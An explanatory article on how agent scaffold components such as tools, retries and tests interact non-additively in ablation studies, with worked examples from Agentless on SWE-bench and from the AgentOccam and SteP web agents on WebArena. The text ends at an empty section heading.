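# Non-additive interactions among agent scaffold components in ablation studies

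## What scaffold components, ablations and interactions are

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works through a task over many steps, such as fixing a bug or placing an order on a website. The model alone only turns text into more text. Everything around it that makes it an agent (the loop that calls it, its tools, its instructions, its memory, the checks on its work) is called the scaffold, or harness. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, write agent = model + harness and treat the two names as near-synonyms. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared scaffolds on a benchmark for general-purpose assistants and found that changing only the scaffold moved one model's accuracy by as much as 28 percentage points.

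A figure like that measures the scaffold as a whole. Developers usually want to know which parts are worth keeping, so they run ablations, which are experiments that remove or add parts and measure the change in performance. But how much a part contributes often depends on which other parts are present.

### The loop and its components

At each step, the model reads a context containing its instructions and the run's history so far. It writes a response, which may include a tool call, and the environment returns a result, such as the output of a command. The scaffold adds this result to the context for the next step. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) represents a run as a string, C₁ G₁ R₁ G₂ R₂ and so on, where C₁ is the opening context, each G is a model response and each R is a result from the environment. In a scaffold that keeps its full history,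 anything a component adds to the string remains available to the model at every later step, so two components can affect each other even if their code doesn't interact directly.

A component is any part of the scaffold that a developer can switch on or off. The usual ones are these:

- Tools: actions the model can request, such as running a shell command, searching files or clicking a link.
- Retries: further attempts after a failure, sometimes from a clean start.
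- Planning: an instruction or a separate step that splits the task into sub-goals.
- Memory: notes or past observations that stay available across steps, or across tasks.
- Reflection: a prompt that asks the model to assess its own last step or failed attempt.
- Prompt sections: separable blocks of the standing instructions, for instance a list of domain vocabulary.
- Checks: ordinary code, such as a test suite or a file validator, that examines the work and may stop the agent from finishing until the work passes.

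Most scaffolds combine several components. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that 11 combine more than one basic loop pattern, such as planning before executing, or generating a patch, testing it and repairing it. At the simple end of the range, Barbaste and colleagues describe mini-SWE-agent as roughly 100 lines of code with a single loop, a single shell tool, a list of messages and limits on cost and steps.

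The experimenter partly decides where one component ends and the next begins. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, gave a coding agent the same file-format check both as a tool it could call while drafting and as a gate it had to pass before it could stop. They count these as two components. An experimenter who counted them as one could not test whether the gate adds anything to the tool.

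### Four kinds of ablation

A leave-one-out test removes one component from the full scaffold. *AblateCell* (2026) writes the effect of component i as f(C) − f(C without i), where f is the score and C is the full set of components. An add-one-in test adds one component to a minimal scaffold. A cumulative ablation adds components one after another in a fixed order and reports the score at each stage. A factorial design runs every combination of components or a planned fraction of them. Running every combination takes 2ᵏ configurations for k on/off components.

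A leave-one-out ablation can show that each component contributes without showing that the components interact. *Agent-Reflex* (2026), which trains agents to recover from their own mistakes, removes five parts of its method one at a time. On one of its two test sets, the score falls from 45.9 to between 41.3 and 44.5, depending on which part is removed. The paper infers that the parts are complementary, but the score would also drop if each part added a fixed amount regardless of the others.

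A cumulative table adds components in a single order, so it shows each component's effect only on top of those added before it. In *Three Roles, One Model* (2026), a small model solves 3.0% of tasks alone, 4.8% with a correction module, and 5.9% with both correction and summarisation modules. Summarisation therefore adds 1.1 points when correction is already in place. The ablation has no run with summarisation alone, so its effect without correction is unknown.

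In all of these designs, the component must also be the only thing that changes. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that deleting a skill from the instructions also shortens the prompt, so the comparison mixes the effect of the guidance with the effect of context length. The component also has to run. Jarmak dropped one task from a tool comparison after an agent worked on it for 41 turns without calling the tool, so both arms had in effect received the same treatment.

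### The interaction of two components

For two components A and B there are four possible scaffolds, and the interaction combines their four scores:

I = f(AB) − f(A) − f(B) + f(none)

Regrouping the terms gives I = [f(AB) − f(B)] − [f(A) − f(none)], which is the effect of A when B is present minus the effect of A when B is absent. Swapping A and B gives the same number. If I is zero, the components are additive, meaning the gain from using both is the sum of their separate gains. The pair delivers less than that sum when I is negative and more when I is positive.

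In an invented example, component A is a tool that runs the project's tests, and component B is a final check that runs the same tests before the agent may stop. Both catch the same mistakes. The bare scaffold solves 60% of tasks, and adding A, B or both raises that to 70%. The interaction is then I = 70 − 70 − 70 + 60 = −10 points. This is redundancy, and the four kinds of ablation each give a different result for it.

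| Design | Scaffolds it runs | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | both, A only, B only | A is worth 0, B is worth 0 |
| Add-one-in | none, A only, B only | A is worth 10, B is worth 10 |
| Cumulative, A first | none, A only, both | A is worth 10, B is worth 0 |
| Factorial | all four | main effects of 5 each, interaction of −10 |

Every number in the last column is correct, but the first three designs each omit one of the four scores in the formula, so none of them can be used to calculate I. More generally, as Jarmak points out, an ablation result is conditional on the configuration from which the component was removed. Even the main effect, which is the change a component makes averaged over all settings of the others, needs careful interpretation. Here it is 5 points, the average of 10 and 0, but adding A doesn't gain 5 points in any scaffold.

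The example also shows how component-wise validation can fail. This practice approves a scaffold revision if the changed component, tested alone against the current version, causes no loss. Suppose one developer removes A, another removes B, and each tests the change against the current full scaffold. Neither sees a loss, so they merge both changes, and the pass rate falls by 10 points.

This kind of overlap also appears in real data, though usually less cleanly. Chong (2026), in *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization*, tested all 16 combinations of four features in a system that answers questions about long documents. Looking up sections through the table of contents raised quality by 0.30 on a five-point scale when a completeness check was off, but by only about 0.06 when the check was on. The formula above gives an interaction of about −0.24. (Chong reports −0.12,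 which matches the common convention in factorial designs of halving the difference, so published interactions are not always directly comparable.) Chong calls the overlap only suggestive. It was the only one of eleven interaction terms whose confidence interval excluded zero, which is about what chance would produce, and it shrank to −0.07 when either of two other language models did the grading.

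An interaction can also reverse a component's effect. If A raises the score from 60% to 66% in the bare scaffold but lowers it from 70% to 65% when B is present, A's effect changes sign, so whether A helps depends on the scaffold. Interactions can also involve three or more components. A three-way interaction is the amount by which the interaction between A and B changes when C is added.

### Harm without interaction

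Papers often conflate harmful components with interactions, though the two findings call for different responses. If a planning prompt lowers the score by 5 points in the bare scaffold, alongside tools and alongside memory, it is harmful but its effect is additive. An interaction occurs when a component's effect changes depending on which other components are present, whether the component is good or bad on average.

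*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) shows how easy it is to conflate the two. It introduces "cross-component interference" as components undermining one another, but its formal definition counts any case in which adding a component to a scaffold lowers the score. The planning prompt just described would always count as interference under this definition, even though its interaction is zero.

Liu's own regressions bear on which of the two was at work. One model gives each component a fixed weight:

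f(S) = c + Σ wᵢsᵢ

Here sᵢ is 1 if component i is on and 0 if it is off. A second model adds a term Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ for every pair, where Jᵢⱼ corresponds to I. When Liu predicted each configuration's score from the others, the additive model accounted for 87% of the variance and the pairwise model for only 75%. Liu concludes that the interference is "primarily additive", which seems right for the averages. But the pairwise model fits 16 coefficients to 32 scores, so it may have predicted poorly because there were too few data to estimate the interactions accurately, even if they exist.

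The distinction matters in practice because, apart from noise, any ablation will detect a harmful additive component, which can then be deleted. But when components interact, the right decision about one depends on decisions about the others.

### Interactions depend on the scale

Whether two effects add depends on the scale used to measure them. Suppose components A and B each raise the pass rate from 50% to 80% on their own. If their effects added in percentage points, the pair would reach 110%, which is impossible, so the interaction on that scale must be negative. Log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p) for a pass rate p, have no upper limit. Each component multiplies the odds of success by four, from 1:1 to 4:1, so if the effects add in log-odds, the pair reaches 16:1, or about 94%. The four pass rates (50%, 80%, 80% and 94%) then have no interaction in log-odds but an interaction of about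 −16 in percentage points.

An interaction can also appear in log-odds but not in percentage points. If an agent scores 80% with neither component, 88% with either one alone and 96% with both, the gains add exactly in percentage points, but in log-odds the gain from both exceeds the sum of the individual gains. Neither scale is the true one. Percentage points are useful for measuring how many more tasks get solved, while log-odds are often fairer for comparing effects at very different starting levels.

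Some interactions remain under any change of scale that keeps the scores in order. Such a change can alter the size of a gain, but it cannot turn a gain into a loss or into nothing. A sign change is therefore an interaction on every scale, and so is complete redundancy, where A helps alone and does nothing beside B. Partial overlap may disappear on another scale, and it is especially hard to interpret near the top of the range, where a second component may seem to add nothing only because the score is already close to its maximum. Ho and colleagues found that on their easier tasks the bare coding agent was already close to the quality ceiling, while on harder ones their added components raised the average similarity to a reference solution from 0.720 to 0.789.

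### Benchmarks and the noise in a pass rate

Most scores in this field are pass rates, the share of a benchmark's tasks that an agent solves. When only one attempt per task counts, the rate is usually called pass@1. The benchmarks that recur are SWE-bench, Terminal-Bench and WebArena. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) consists of 2,294 real issues from 12 Python projects on GitHub, and an agent solves one by producing a code change that passes the project's tests. SWE-bench Lite is a subset of 300 more self-contained issues that is cheaper to run, and SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 that software engineers screened for faulty tests and vague descriptions. The version of Terminal-Bench that *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes has 89 hand-made command-line tasks, each with its own container and test suite. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues,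 2023) sets 812 tasks on self-hosted copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content-management system, and checks whether the agent achieved the goal.

SWE-bench Verified has become a poor measure of frontier models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports material flaws in 59.4% of 138 hard tasks the company re-examined, along with signs that models had seen solutions in training. These problems should matter less in an ablation, because every arm uses the same model, but a task that the model can solve from memory will not show what a component does.

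The size of a benchmark limits what an ablation on it can detect. If an agent solves a share p of n tasks, the standard error of that pass rate is √(p(1−p)/n), which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting beside every score. For an agent that solves 70% of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 300), or 2.6 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from about 65% to 75%. At the same pass rate on Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks, the standard error is 4.9 points. An estimate of an interaction is noisier still because it combines four such rates.

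The formula treats tasks as independent draws, but WebArena's 812 tasks come from only 241 templates, and Miller shows that related questions can make the true error up to three times the formula's estimate. By contrast, comparing scaffolds task by task on the same tasks usually removes some of the noise, because a hard task tends to be hard for all of them. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual intervals fail on small benchmarks. For example, an agent that solves 20 tasks out of 20 gets a standard error of zero, which is clearly too low. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which stays sensible near 0% and 100%.

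Scores also vary by chance from run to run, so researchers often repeat a run with several seeds (random starting values) to measure the variation. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their agent configurations ten times on SWE-bench Verified. The gap between the best and worst runs was 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. The spread persisted when they set the model's sampling temperature, which controls how randomly it picks each word, to zero. Many of the component effects in ablation tables are no larger than these gaps.

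## Agentless: a fixed pipeline that matched elaborate coding agents

In 2024 most open-source coding agents let the model decide which file to open, when to run a test and when to stop. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, questioned whether models needed that freedom, and built a scaffold without it. Agentless calls a language model at predetermined points in a fixed order, and ordinary code does everything else. It performed about as well as the agents of its day. Its ablations are also an early and fairly detailed example of components whose value depends on one another, although they omit some of the runs needed to measure that dependence.

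### The three phases

The first phase, localization, finds the code that has to change. Agentless gives the model (GPT-4o in the main experiments) the issue and a tree of the repository's file names, and the model lists suspicious files. An embedding search, which scores pieces of code by their numerical similarity to the issue text, proposes more, and Agentless keeps the top three. It then gives the model a skeleton of each file, mostly the headers of its classes and functions, and the model picks the relevant ones. Finally, Agentless provides the full code for those, and the model lists the places to edit. Agentless samples this last step four times, with some randomness, producing four sets of edit locations.

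The second phase is repair. For each set of locations, the model receives the code around each location, with ten extra lines on either side, and writes ten candidate patches as small search-and-replace edits. This produces 40 patches per issue.

The third phase selects one of the candidate patches. Because the tests that grade a SWE-bench solution are hidden, Agentless uses its own. Its regression tests are the project's existing tests, minus those the model flags as ones a correct fix might legitimately change, and it keeps the patches that fail the fewest. The model also writes reproduction tests, scripts that should report the bug on the original code and report it gone once a patch has fixed it. Agentless samples 40 of these scripts, discards any that fail to reproduce the bug, and uses the most common of the rest. It then drops the patches that fail this script, unless all of them fail,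 in which case it ignores the script. A majority vote among the remaining patches picks the one to submit, with patches that differ only in spacing or comments counting as the same.

The model never chooses the next step or sees the test results for its patches. Rombaut places Agentless at one end of a range of control strategies, as a fixed pipeline with no feedback loop. Scaffolds that search a tree of possible actions are at the other end.

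### What the total score showed

Agentless solved 96 of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite (32.0%) at an average cost of $0.70 each. No open-source system had solved more, but eight closed systems had, the best of them reaching 43.0%. Most of those eight had no public code or record of their steps, and one, Isoform, was an extension of an earlier version of Agentless.

Agentless's lead over other open-source systems was partly due to chance. AutoCodeRover-v2, which also used GPT-4o, solved 92 issues, and the standard error at this pass rate is about 8 issues. The lead over SWE-agent is much less likely to be due to chance. SWE-agent, which lets the model use commands for viewing, editing and running code in any order, solved 55 issues with GPT-4o at $2.53 each. Moatless, another open-source agent, cost less than Agentless and solved 74 issues with GPT-4o at $0.14 each.

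This result shows that GPT-4o could solve 32% of these issues without choosing its own steps, but not that choosing steps or using SWE-agent's tools was worthless. Agentless removes the open loop, but it also adds four sets of locations, 40 patches and two kinds of test, and its 41-issue lead is the net effect of all these differences. There is no intermediate configuration between the two scaffolds, so comparing them can't isolate any main effect or interaction, or rule out that a hybrid would have beaten both.

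Xia and colleagues sorted the issues by how much the description revealed about the bug's location. Agentless performed about as well as the leading closed agents when the description contained a file name, a stack trace or a useful keyword. The closed agents did better when it contained no clue, which Xia and colleagues attribute to those agents' code-search tools. This suggests that free exploration helped with those issues, a benefit that equal totals can hide.

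### Better localization without more fixes

The localization ablation measures how often the true edit location is still in the material passed to the next step. Prompting the model for files retains the right one 78.7% of the time, embedding search alone does so 70.3% of the time, and the two together reach 81.7%. Embedding search therefore finds the right file for most issues but adds only 3 percentage points to prompting. The two methods are redundant, as in the earlier test-tool example, but the issues they miss overlap much less than completely.

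In their experiment on the four sets of edit locations, Xia and colleagues compared three ways of passing locations to the repair phase, each with 40 patches in total.

| Locations passed to repair | True location included | Average lines of code | Issues fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One greedy set | 50.7% | 189 | 88 |
| Four sampled sets, merged | 56.3% | 342 | 85 |
| Four sampled sets, kept separate | 48.3–49.7% each | 165–213 each | 96 |

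The model produces the greedy set by always choosing its most probable next word. Merging the four sampled sets finds the true location more often but yields three fewer fixes. Keeping the sets separate yields the most fixes, even though each set is slightly less accurate than the greedy one. Xia and colleagues argue that merging forces the model to read more code at once, whereas separate sets offer different locations and keep each prompt short.

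That account plausibly describes a real interaction, in which the value of sampling more locations depends on how the repair phase uses them, but some of the gaps in the table are too small to support it. Merging clearly improves localization, because the merged set contains every location in the four sampled sets and covers 20 more issues than the best single sample.

The fix counts are much less certain. All three setups ran on the same issues, so the appropriate check is a paired one, which counts the issues that only one of the two setups solved. A difference of 3 can't reach significance in such a test. Even if greedy had won all three disputed issues and lost none, an exact sign test would give p = 0.25. The difference of 8 between separate and greedy sets would pass at the 5% level only if the change had gained at most ten issues and lost at most two. The difference of 11 between separate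 and merged sets would pass if the change had lost at most seven. (These thresholds are calculated from the published totals, which don't show how many issues switched.)

Merging the sets clearly improved localization but produced no visible gain in fixes. The results suggest an advantage for separate sets, though they don't establish that merging hurts. Still, a developer who judged this component only by its own metric, localization accuracy, would have approved merging and rejected the setup that Agentless uses.

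### Retries depend on selection

Agentless retries by sampling many patches at once, and extra patches help only if the scaffold can select a good one. In the selection ablation, a majority vote over all 40 patches fixes 77 issues. Adding regression tests raises this to 81, and adding reproduction tests as well raises it to 96. However, 126 issues had a correct patch among their 40 samples, so selection lost 30 issues that the repair phase had solved.

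With the full selection procedure, four patches per issue (one from each location set) already fix 80 issues. Gains level off near 40 patches. Xia and colleagues attribute the plateau to majority voting, because later samples can rarely overturn a patch that has a majority.

Putting these figures together gives three of the four scores needed to calculate the interaction between sampling and testing:

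| | Majority vote only | Vote and both kinds of test |
|---|---|---|
| 4 patches | not reported | 80 fixes |
| 40 patches | 77 fixes | 96 fixes |

If x is the missing score, for four patches and a vote without tests, the interaction is 96 − 77 − 80 + x, or x − 61 issues. The two components are additive only if x is 61, which would mean that the other 36 patches add 16 fixes even without tests. That seems unlikely if extra samples rarely change the vote. The interaction is therefore probably positive, meaning that tests make extra patches more valuable and vice versa, but measuring its size requires the fourth run.

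Sampling and selection should interact because the pass rate is the share of issues with a correct patch among the samples, multiplied by the share of those issues for which selection picks a correct patch. For Agentless, that is 42.0% × 76%, or 32%. With the vote alone, selection picks a correct patch for 61% of those issues. Raising that share to 76% adds about 6 percentage points to the pass rate, but it would add only 3 if sampling had produced correct patches for half as many issues. Factors that multiply always interact when measured in percentage points, though their effects add on a log scale.

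Later work with a variant called Agentless Mini shows a similar flattening. *Satori-SWE* (2025) compiles results in which one fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter model scores 37.0% on SWE-bench Verified with 80 samples, 40.0% with 160, and only 41.0% with 500.

#### Why unreliable tests still helped

Adding reproduction tests produced the largest gain in the ablation, even though more than half of the tests would reject the correct fix. Agentless obtained a test for 213 of the 300 issues, but only 94 of those tests showed the bug as resolved when Xia and colleagues applied the developers' fix.

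In a hypothetical issue with 40 patches, 25 are the same wrong patch and 6 are the same correct one, so the vote picks the wrong patch. A valid reproduction test removes the 25, and the correct patch wins. If the test is broken and rejects every patch, Agentless ignores it and falls back on the vote, so the result is no worse than without the test. A broken test does damage only if it rejects a correct patch that would have won and accepts some wrong one. Regression tests make this rarer because they are applied first and may already have removed the wrong patch.

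The filter can therefore be wrong often and still help, as long as its errors mostly trigger the fallback. So its value depends on two other parts of the scaffold, the fallback and the regression tests. If the same test script had been used as a strict gate with no fallback, it could easily have lowered the score.

Writing tests isn't useful in every scaffold. Rombaut cites a 2026 experiment by Chen and colleagues with a minimal scaffold, in which prompts encouraging or discouraging test writing changed the pass rate by at most 2.6 points. Reproduction tests added 5 points in Agentless. The two numbers aren't directly comparable because the models and benchmarks differ, but Agentless uses its tests to choose between existing patches, which a minimal scaffold doesn't do.

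#### The order of the rows

The selection ablation is cumulative, so it measures the contributions of regression and reproduction tests in only one order. Adding regression tests to voting resolved 4 more issues, and then adding reproduction tests resolved another 15, for a total of 96. No run used reproduction tests without regression tests. If such a run had also resolved 96 issues, adding regression tests last would have contributed nothing. If it had resolved only 85, because bad reproduction tests let harmful patches through, adding regression tests last would have contributed 11.

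Only the larger gain is likely to be more than noise. A net gain of 4 issues can't pass a paired test at the 5% level, while a net gain of 15 would pass unless the filter had also lost about 18 or more issues. The reproduction tests cost $0.25 per issue, more than a third of the total budget.

### The same model under different scaffolds

OpenAI soon adopted Agentless to run GPT-4o and then o1 on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. With GPT-4o, Agentless solved 38.8% of them. The benchmark's leaderboard became the main place to compare scaffolds, but *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) found that most combinations of models appear in only one submission, so there is often no way to separate the scaffold's effect from the model's.

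*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao et al., 2026) collects cases where several scaffolds used the same model. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang et al., 2026) collects other scaffolds' leads over mini-SWE-agent, the minimal scaffold with a single shell tool. The table combines their figures, all given as the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores for SWE-agent and OpenHands are the mini-SWE-agent score plus the leads from *Beyond the Model*.

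| Model | Agentless | mini-SWE-agent | SWE-agent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.8 | – | 23.2 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.8 | – | 33.6 | 53.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | 52.8 | 62.4 | 66.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | – | 64.9 | 66.6 or 69.0 | 70.4 or 72.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 76.8 | – | 77.6 |

OpenHands is a much larger scaffold than Agentless, with file editing, web browsing and interactive Python. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it scored only 2.2 points higher, a difference of 11 tasks. SWE-agent's 33.6% isn't directly comparable because it used an earlier release of that model. These sources contain no Agentless score with Claude 3.7 Sonnet or any later model in that family, so it's unclear whether a fixed pipeline would still score close to larger scaffolds.

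Agents with similar totals can solve rather different sets of tasks. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) compared the Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs of OpenHands, Agentless and a simpler interactive agent called Tools. Agentless solved 30 tasks that neither of the others did. From the published counts, the three together solved 335 of the 500 tasks, against 265 for OpenHands alone. Some of this difference is variation between runs, since repeating one agent would also solve some new tasks and lose some old ones, so the counts overstate how complementary the scaffolds' strengths are.

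#### A shrinking lead

Hu and colleagues found that the lead of elaborate scaffolds over mini-SWE-agent shrank as the Claude models improved. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, the lead fell from 13.6 to 5.5 points for OpenHands, from 9.6 to 4.1 for SWE-agent and from 10.4 to 7.5 for Tools. They conclude that complex scaffolds mainly compensate for weaker models on this kind of task.

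This is an interaction between the scaffold and the model, and scores approaching 100% don't fully explain it. The odds ratio between OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent also falls, from about 1.8 to 1.3, though the ratio for Tools changes only slightly, from 1.5 to 1.4. If the four runs are independent, the 8-point drop for OpenHands has a standard error of about 4.3 points, so even the largest of the three drops is borderline. All three are measured against the same two mini-SWE-agent scores, so they aren't independent confirmations.

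The published scores also differ somewhat between sources. Hu and colleagues' figures imply 69.0% for SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, but *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) lists an official submission at 66.6%, which would cut the lead over mini-SWE-agent to under 2 points. For OpenHands with the same model, Guo and colleagues give 70.4%, while *Confucius Code Agent* (2025) gives 72.8%, which would widen the lead to about 8 points. An official submission from the software company EPAM, also with Claude Sonnet 4, still had a large lead, scoring 76.8%, nearly 12 points above mini-SWE-agent.

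Hu and colleagues also ran their own comparison on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor benchmark, with mini-SWE-agent and a fuller scaffold called OpenCode. For the Qwen family, OpenCode's lead narrowed from about 6 points with the weakest model to 2.7 with the strongest. DeepSeek models showed no steady trend: the lead was small for DeepSeek-R1, larger for the middle models, and 0.6 points for the newest. On tasks that require building a whole program, the pattern reversed, and only the strongest models consistently gained from OpenCode. (The same study used mini-SWE-agent as the base for controlled tests of individual components.)

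An ablation's result also depends on the model used. Agentless located code better from file skeletons than from complete files, and Xia and colleagues think this was because GPT-4o had trouble with long inputs. A newer model might do as well with complete files.

#### mini-SWE-agent with newer models

The SWE-bench team announced mini-SWE-agent in July 2025 with a score of 65% on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark's default leaderboard view now uses it to compare models under the same simple conditions. Willison (2026) reproduced the February results in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*. Claude Opus 4.5 led with 76.8%, followed by Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5 at 75.8% each. Guo and colleagues list later scores of 82.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 82.6% for GPT-5.5.

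Bash-only scores kept rising. Vals AI, an evaluation company, also gives every model only a shell. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), the top score in its tests had reached 97.0% by September 2026, and the company has archived the benchmark as saturated. A better scaffold could solve at most 15 more tasks than that top scorer.

The scores in these comparisons were not all produced under the same conditions. The SWE-bench maintainers warn that versions 1 and 2 of mini-SWE-agent may not be comparable, because version 1 reads commands from the model's text and version 2 uses the model's built-in tool calling. Version 1 also sets the temperature to zero where possible, while version 2 leaves it unset. Guo and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% under mini-SWE-agent with extended thinking and 74.4% with medium reasoning. That 2.4-point gap is three times the gap between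 mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands in the table. Guo and colleagues also warn that retry budgets differ between submissions, and the number of attempts was one of the main factors affecting Agentless's score.

### Doubts about SWE-bench Verified

All of these comparisons rely on a benchmark that was heavily criticized in 2026. OpenAI's audit covered only tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently, so the high rate of flaws doesn't apply to the full benchmark, but the audit still found about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the 500. The most common flaw was a test that requires a detail of the original solution, such as a function name that the issue never mentions. An agent that remembers the solution can pass such a test, but even a capable agent is unlikely to pass it otherwise. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that it considered almost impossible.

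Memorization makes localization particularly hard to evaluate. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an experiment by Liang and colleagues in which models named the right file from memory up to 76% of the time on benchmark repositories, compared with at most 53% on other repositories. A search tool or a localization phase may therefore appear to contribute less on this benchmark than it would on unfamiliar code.

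Contamination seems to distort comparisons between scaffolds less than it distorts the scores themselves. When *BenchChecker* (2026) removed tasks that showed signs of contamination, the scores of the top ten submissions fell by up to 11.8% in relative terms. The seven submissions that used Claude 4 models all fell by 8 to 11%. Scores fell more on hard tasks, by over 20% on those that take an engineer one to four hours.

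Weak tests may distort rankings more. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests for 251 of the 500 tasks, and agents' scores fell by an average of 14.56 points. Four of the top five agents changed rank significantly. A difference of two or three points between scaffolds could therefore arise because one happens to write more wrong patches that the original tests accept.

In February 2026, the research group Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits together, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, which is now labeled "Flawed". Scores rose significantly, but we can't tell from the combined upgrade which of the three changes was responsible.

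OpenAI recommended moving to SWE-bench Pro, but that benchmark also had faults. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed 480 of its 731 tasks and kept 642. It also compared scaffolds more cleanly than any leaderboard allows, by running three models under each of three scaffolds (mini-SWE-agent, Pi and OpenCode) on the same tasks. Pi and OpenCode add structured tools for reading, searching and editing to the shell, and don't have mini-SWE-agent's 30-second limit on each command.

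| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

For GLM-5.3, no difference between scaffolds was significant. For example, mini-SWE-agent alone solved 15 tasks and Pi alone solved 21 (p = 0.41). Inkling scored 7.5 points lower with Pi than with OpenCode, which is surprising because the two offer similar kinds of tools. A list of components evidently omits something that affects Inkling's performance. Across all runs, scaffold explained 0.29% of the variance in outcomes and the interaction between model and scaffold explained 0.36%, while variation between runs on the same task accounted for 65%.

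The scaffolds differed more in token use than in pass rate. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task under Pi and 2.6 million under mini-SWE-agent, but its pass rates differed by only 1.5 points.

Dan and colleagues describe Inkling as the exception among the three models. That is true in percentage points, but the other two models score close to the maximum, which leaves little room for a difference. In odds, GLM-5.3 is the exception because it shows no advantage for OpenCode over Pi, while the odds of success with OpenCode are about 2.1 times those with Pi for Inkling and 1.8 times for Kimi K3.

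## AgentOccam and SteP: two web-agent improvements that do not add up

Each of the Agentless ablations lacked a run needed to calculate an interaction. For the web agents SteP and AgentOccam, all four runs are available: the plain agent, the agent with each improvement alone, and the agent with both. SteP gives an agent human-written strategies for common tasks, while AgentOccam reduces the actions an agent can take and the page text it has to read. On WebArena, each at least doubles the plain agent's pass rate, but an agent that uses both does no better than AgentOccam alone.

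### How the two agents work

A text-based web agent usually reads each page as an outline of its links, buttons and other elements, then replies with one action, such as clicking a link or typing in a search box. In *SteP*, Sodhi, Branavan and colleagues (2023) found that such agents often failed because they couldn't navigate a site. They wrote 14 "policies" for WebArena, each a prompt with instructions and examples for one kind of sub-task, such as searching a list of orders. Policies can call one another, and SteP tracks the calls in a stack. The policy on top has control and is given only its own history. When it finishes, it returns its answer to the policy below. For example, to find all of a user's commits, a search policy goes through the repositories and calls a second copy of itself to search each one.

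SteP therefore combines written knowledge about the sites with a way of organizing it. Sodhi and colleagues partly separated the two by putting as many of the instructions as would fit into a single prompt. The single prompt solved 20% of tasks with a limit of 4,000 tokens and 23% with a limit of 8,000, compared with 33% for the stack and 15% for an earlier agent without the instructions. Sodhi and colleagues found that the longer prompt did worse than the shorter one on some kinds of request, and they think the extra text distracted the model. But each kind has only three to five tasks, so some of these drops amount to a single task.

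Sodhi and colleagues also ran a full two-by-two comparison on MiniWoB++, a set of 45 simpler web tasks. Adding worked examples raised the pass rate from 60% to 72% with a single prompt, and from 65% to 96% with the stack. These figures give an interaction of +19 points, meaning that the stack and the examples together improved the pass rate by 19 points more than the sum of their separate gains. Part of this interaction may come from the number of examples, because the stack's separate prompts had room for more of them.

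*AgentOccam* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), by contrast, uses no worked examples or site-specific instructions. It removes actions that models rarely need or often misuse, such as hovering over an element or pressing a key combination. It also removes scrolling and gives the model the whole page instead, with duplicate labels merged and tables written more compactly. From earlier pages, the agent keeps only the elements the model marked as relevant, along with their surroundings. The design also adds two planning commands, "branch" to start a sub-plan and "prune" to abandon one that isn't working.

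These changes affect only what the model reads and which actions it can request. Yang and colleagues considered them "orthogonal and complementary" to other agent strategies and tested this by combining AgentOccam with SteP.

### The four scores

Yang and colleagues reran the plain WebArena agent and SteP, so all four scores come from GPT-4 Turbo on the same 812 tasks, with the same corrections to the benchmark's faulty graders.

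| | Without SteP | With SteP | Effect of SteP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 16.5% | 33.3% | +16.8 |
| AgentOccam | 43.1% | 41.1% | −2.0 |

The interaction is −2.0 − 16.8, or −18.8 points. If the two gains had added, the combined agent would have solved 59.9% of tasks.

The interaction is far too large to be noise. Its standard error is 3.2 points if the four runs are treated as independent. That may be too low, because many WebArena tasks share a template. But even if tasks from the same template always succeeded or failed together, the standard error would be about 5.9 points, and the interaction would still be more than three times as large. The interaction is also present in log-odds, at about −1.0 with a standard error of 0.16. Adding SteP multiplies the plain agent's odds of success by 2.5 and AgentOccam's by 0.92.

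The comparison firmly establishes that a large benefit disappeared, but it is less clear that SteP harms AgentOccam. The 2.0-point loss amounts to 16 tasks, with a standard error of 2.5 points, so the true effect could be a small gain.

SteP is also a whole agent with its own prompts and control loop, so combining it with AgentOccam isn't a strict component swap. Yang and colleagues' action counts for the combined agent show no branch or prune commands, but they do show 198 hovers and 132 jumps to a web address, two actions that AgentOccam removes. A closer match might be AgentOccam before Yang and colleagues added planning, which scored 38.2%. Against that version, SteP adds 2.9 points and the interaction shrinks to −13.9, still more than four standard errors from zero.

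### Where SteP's benefit went

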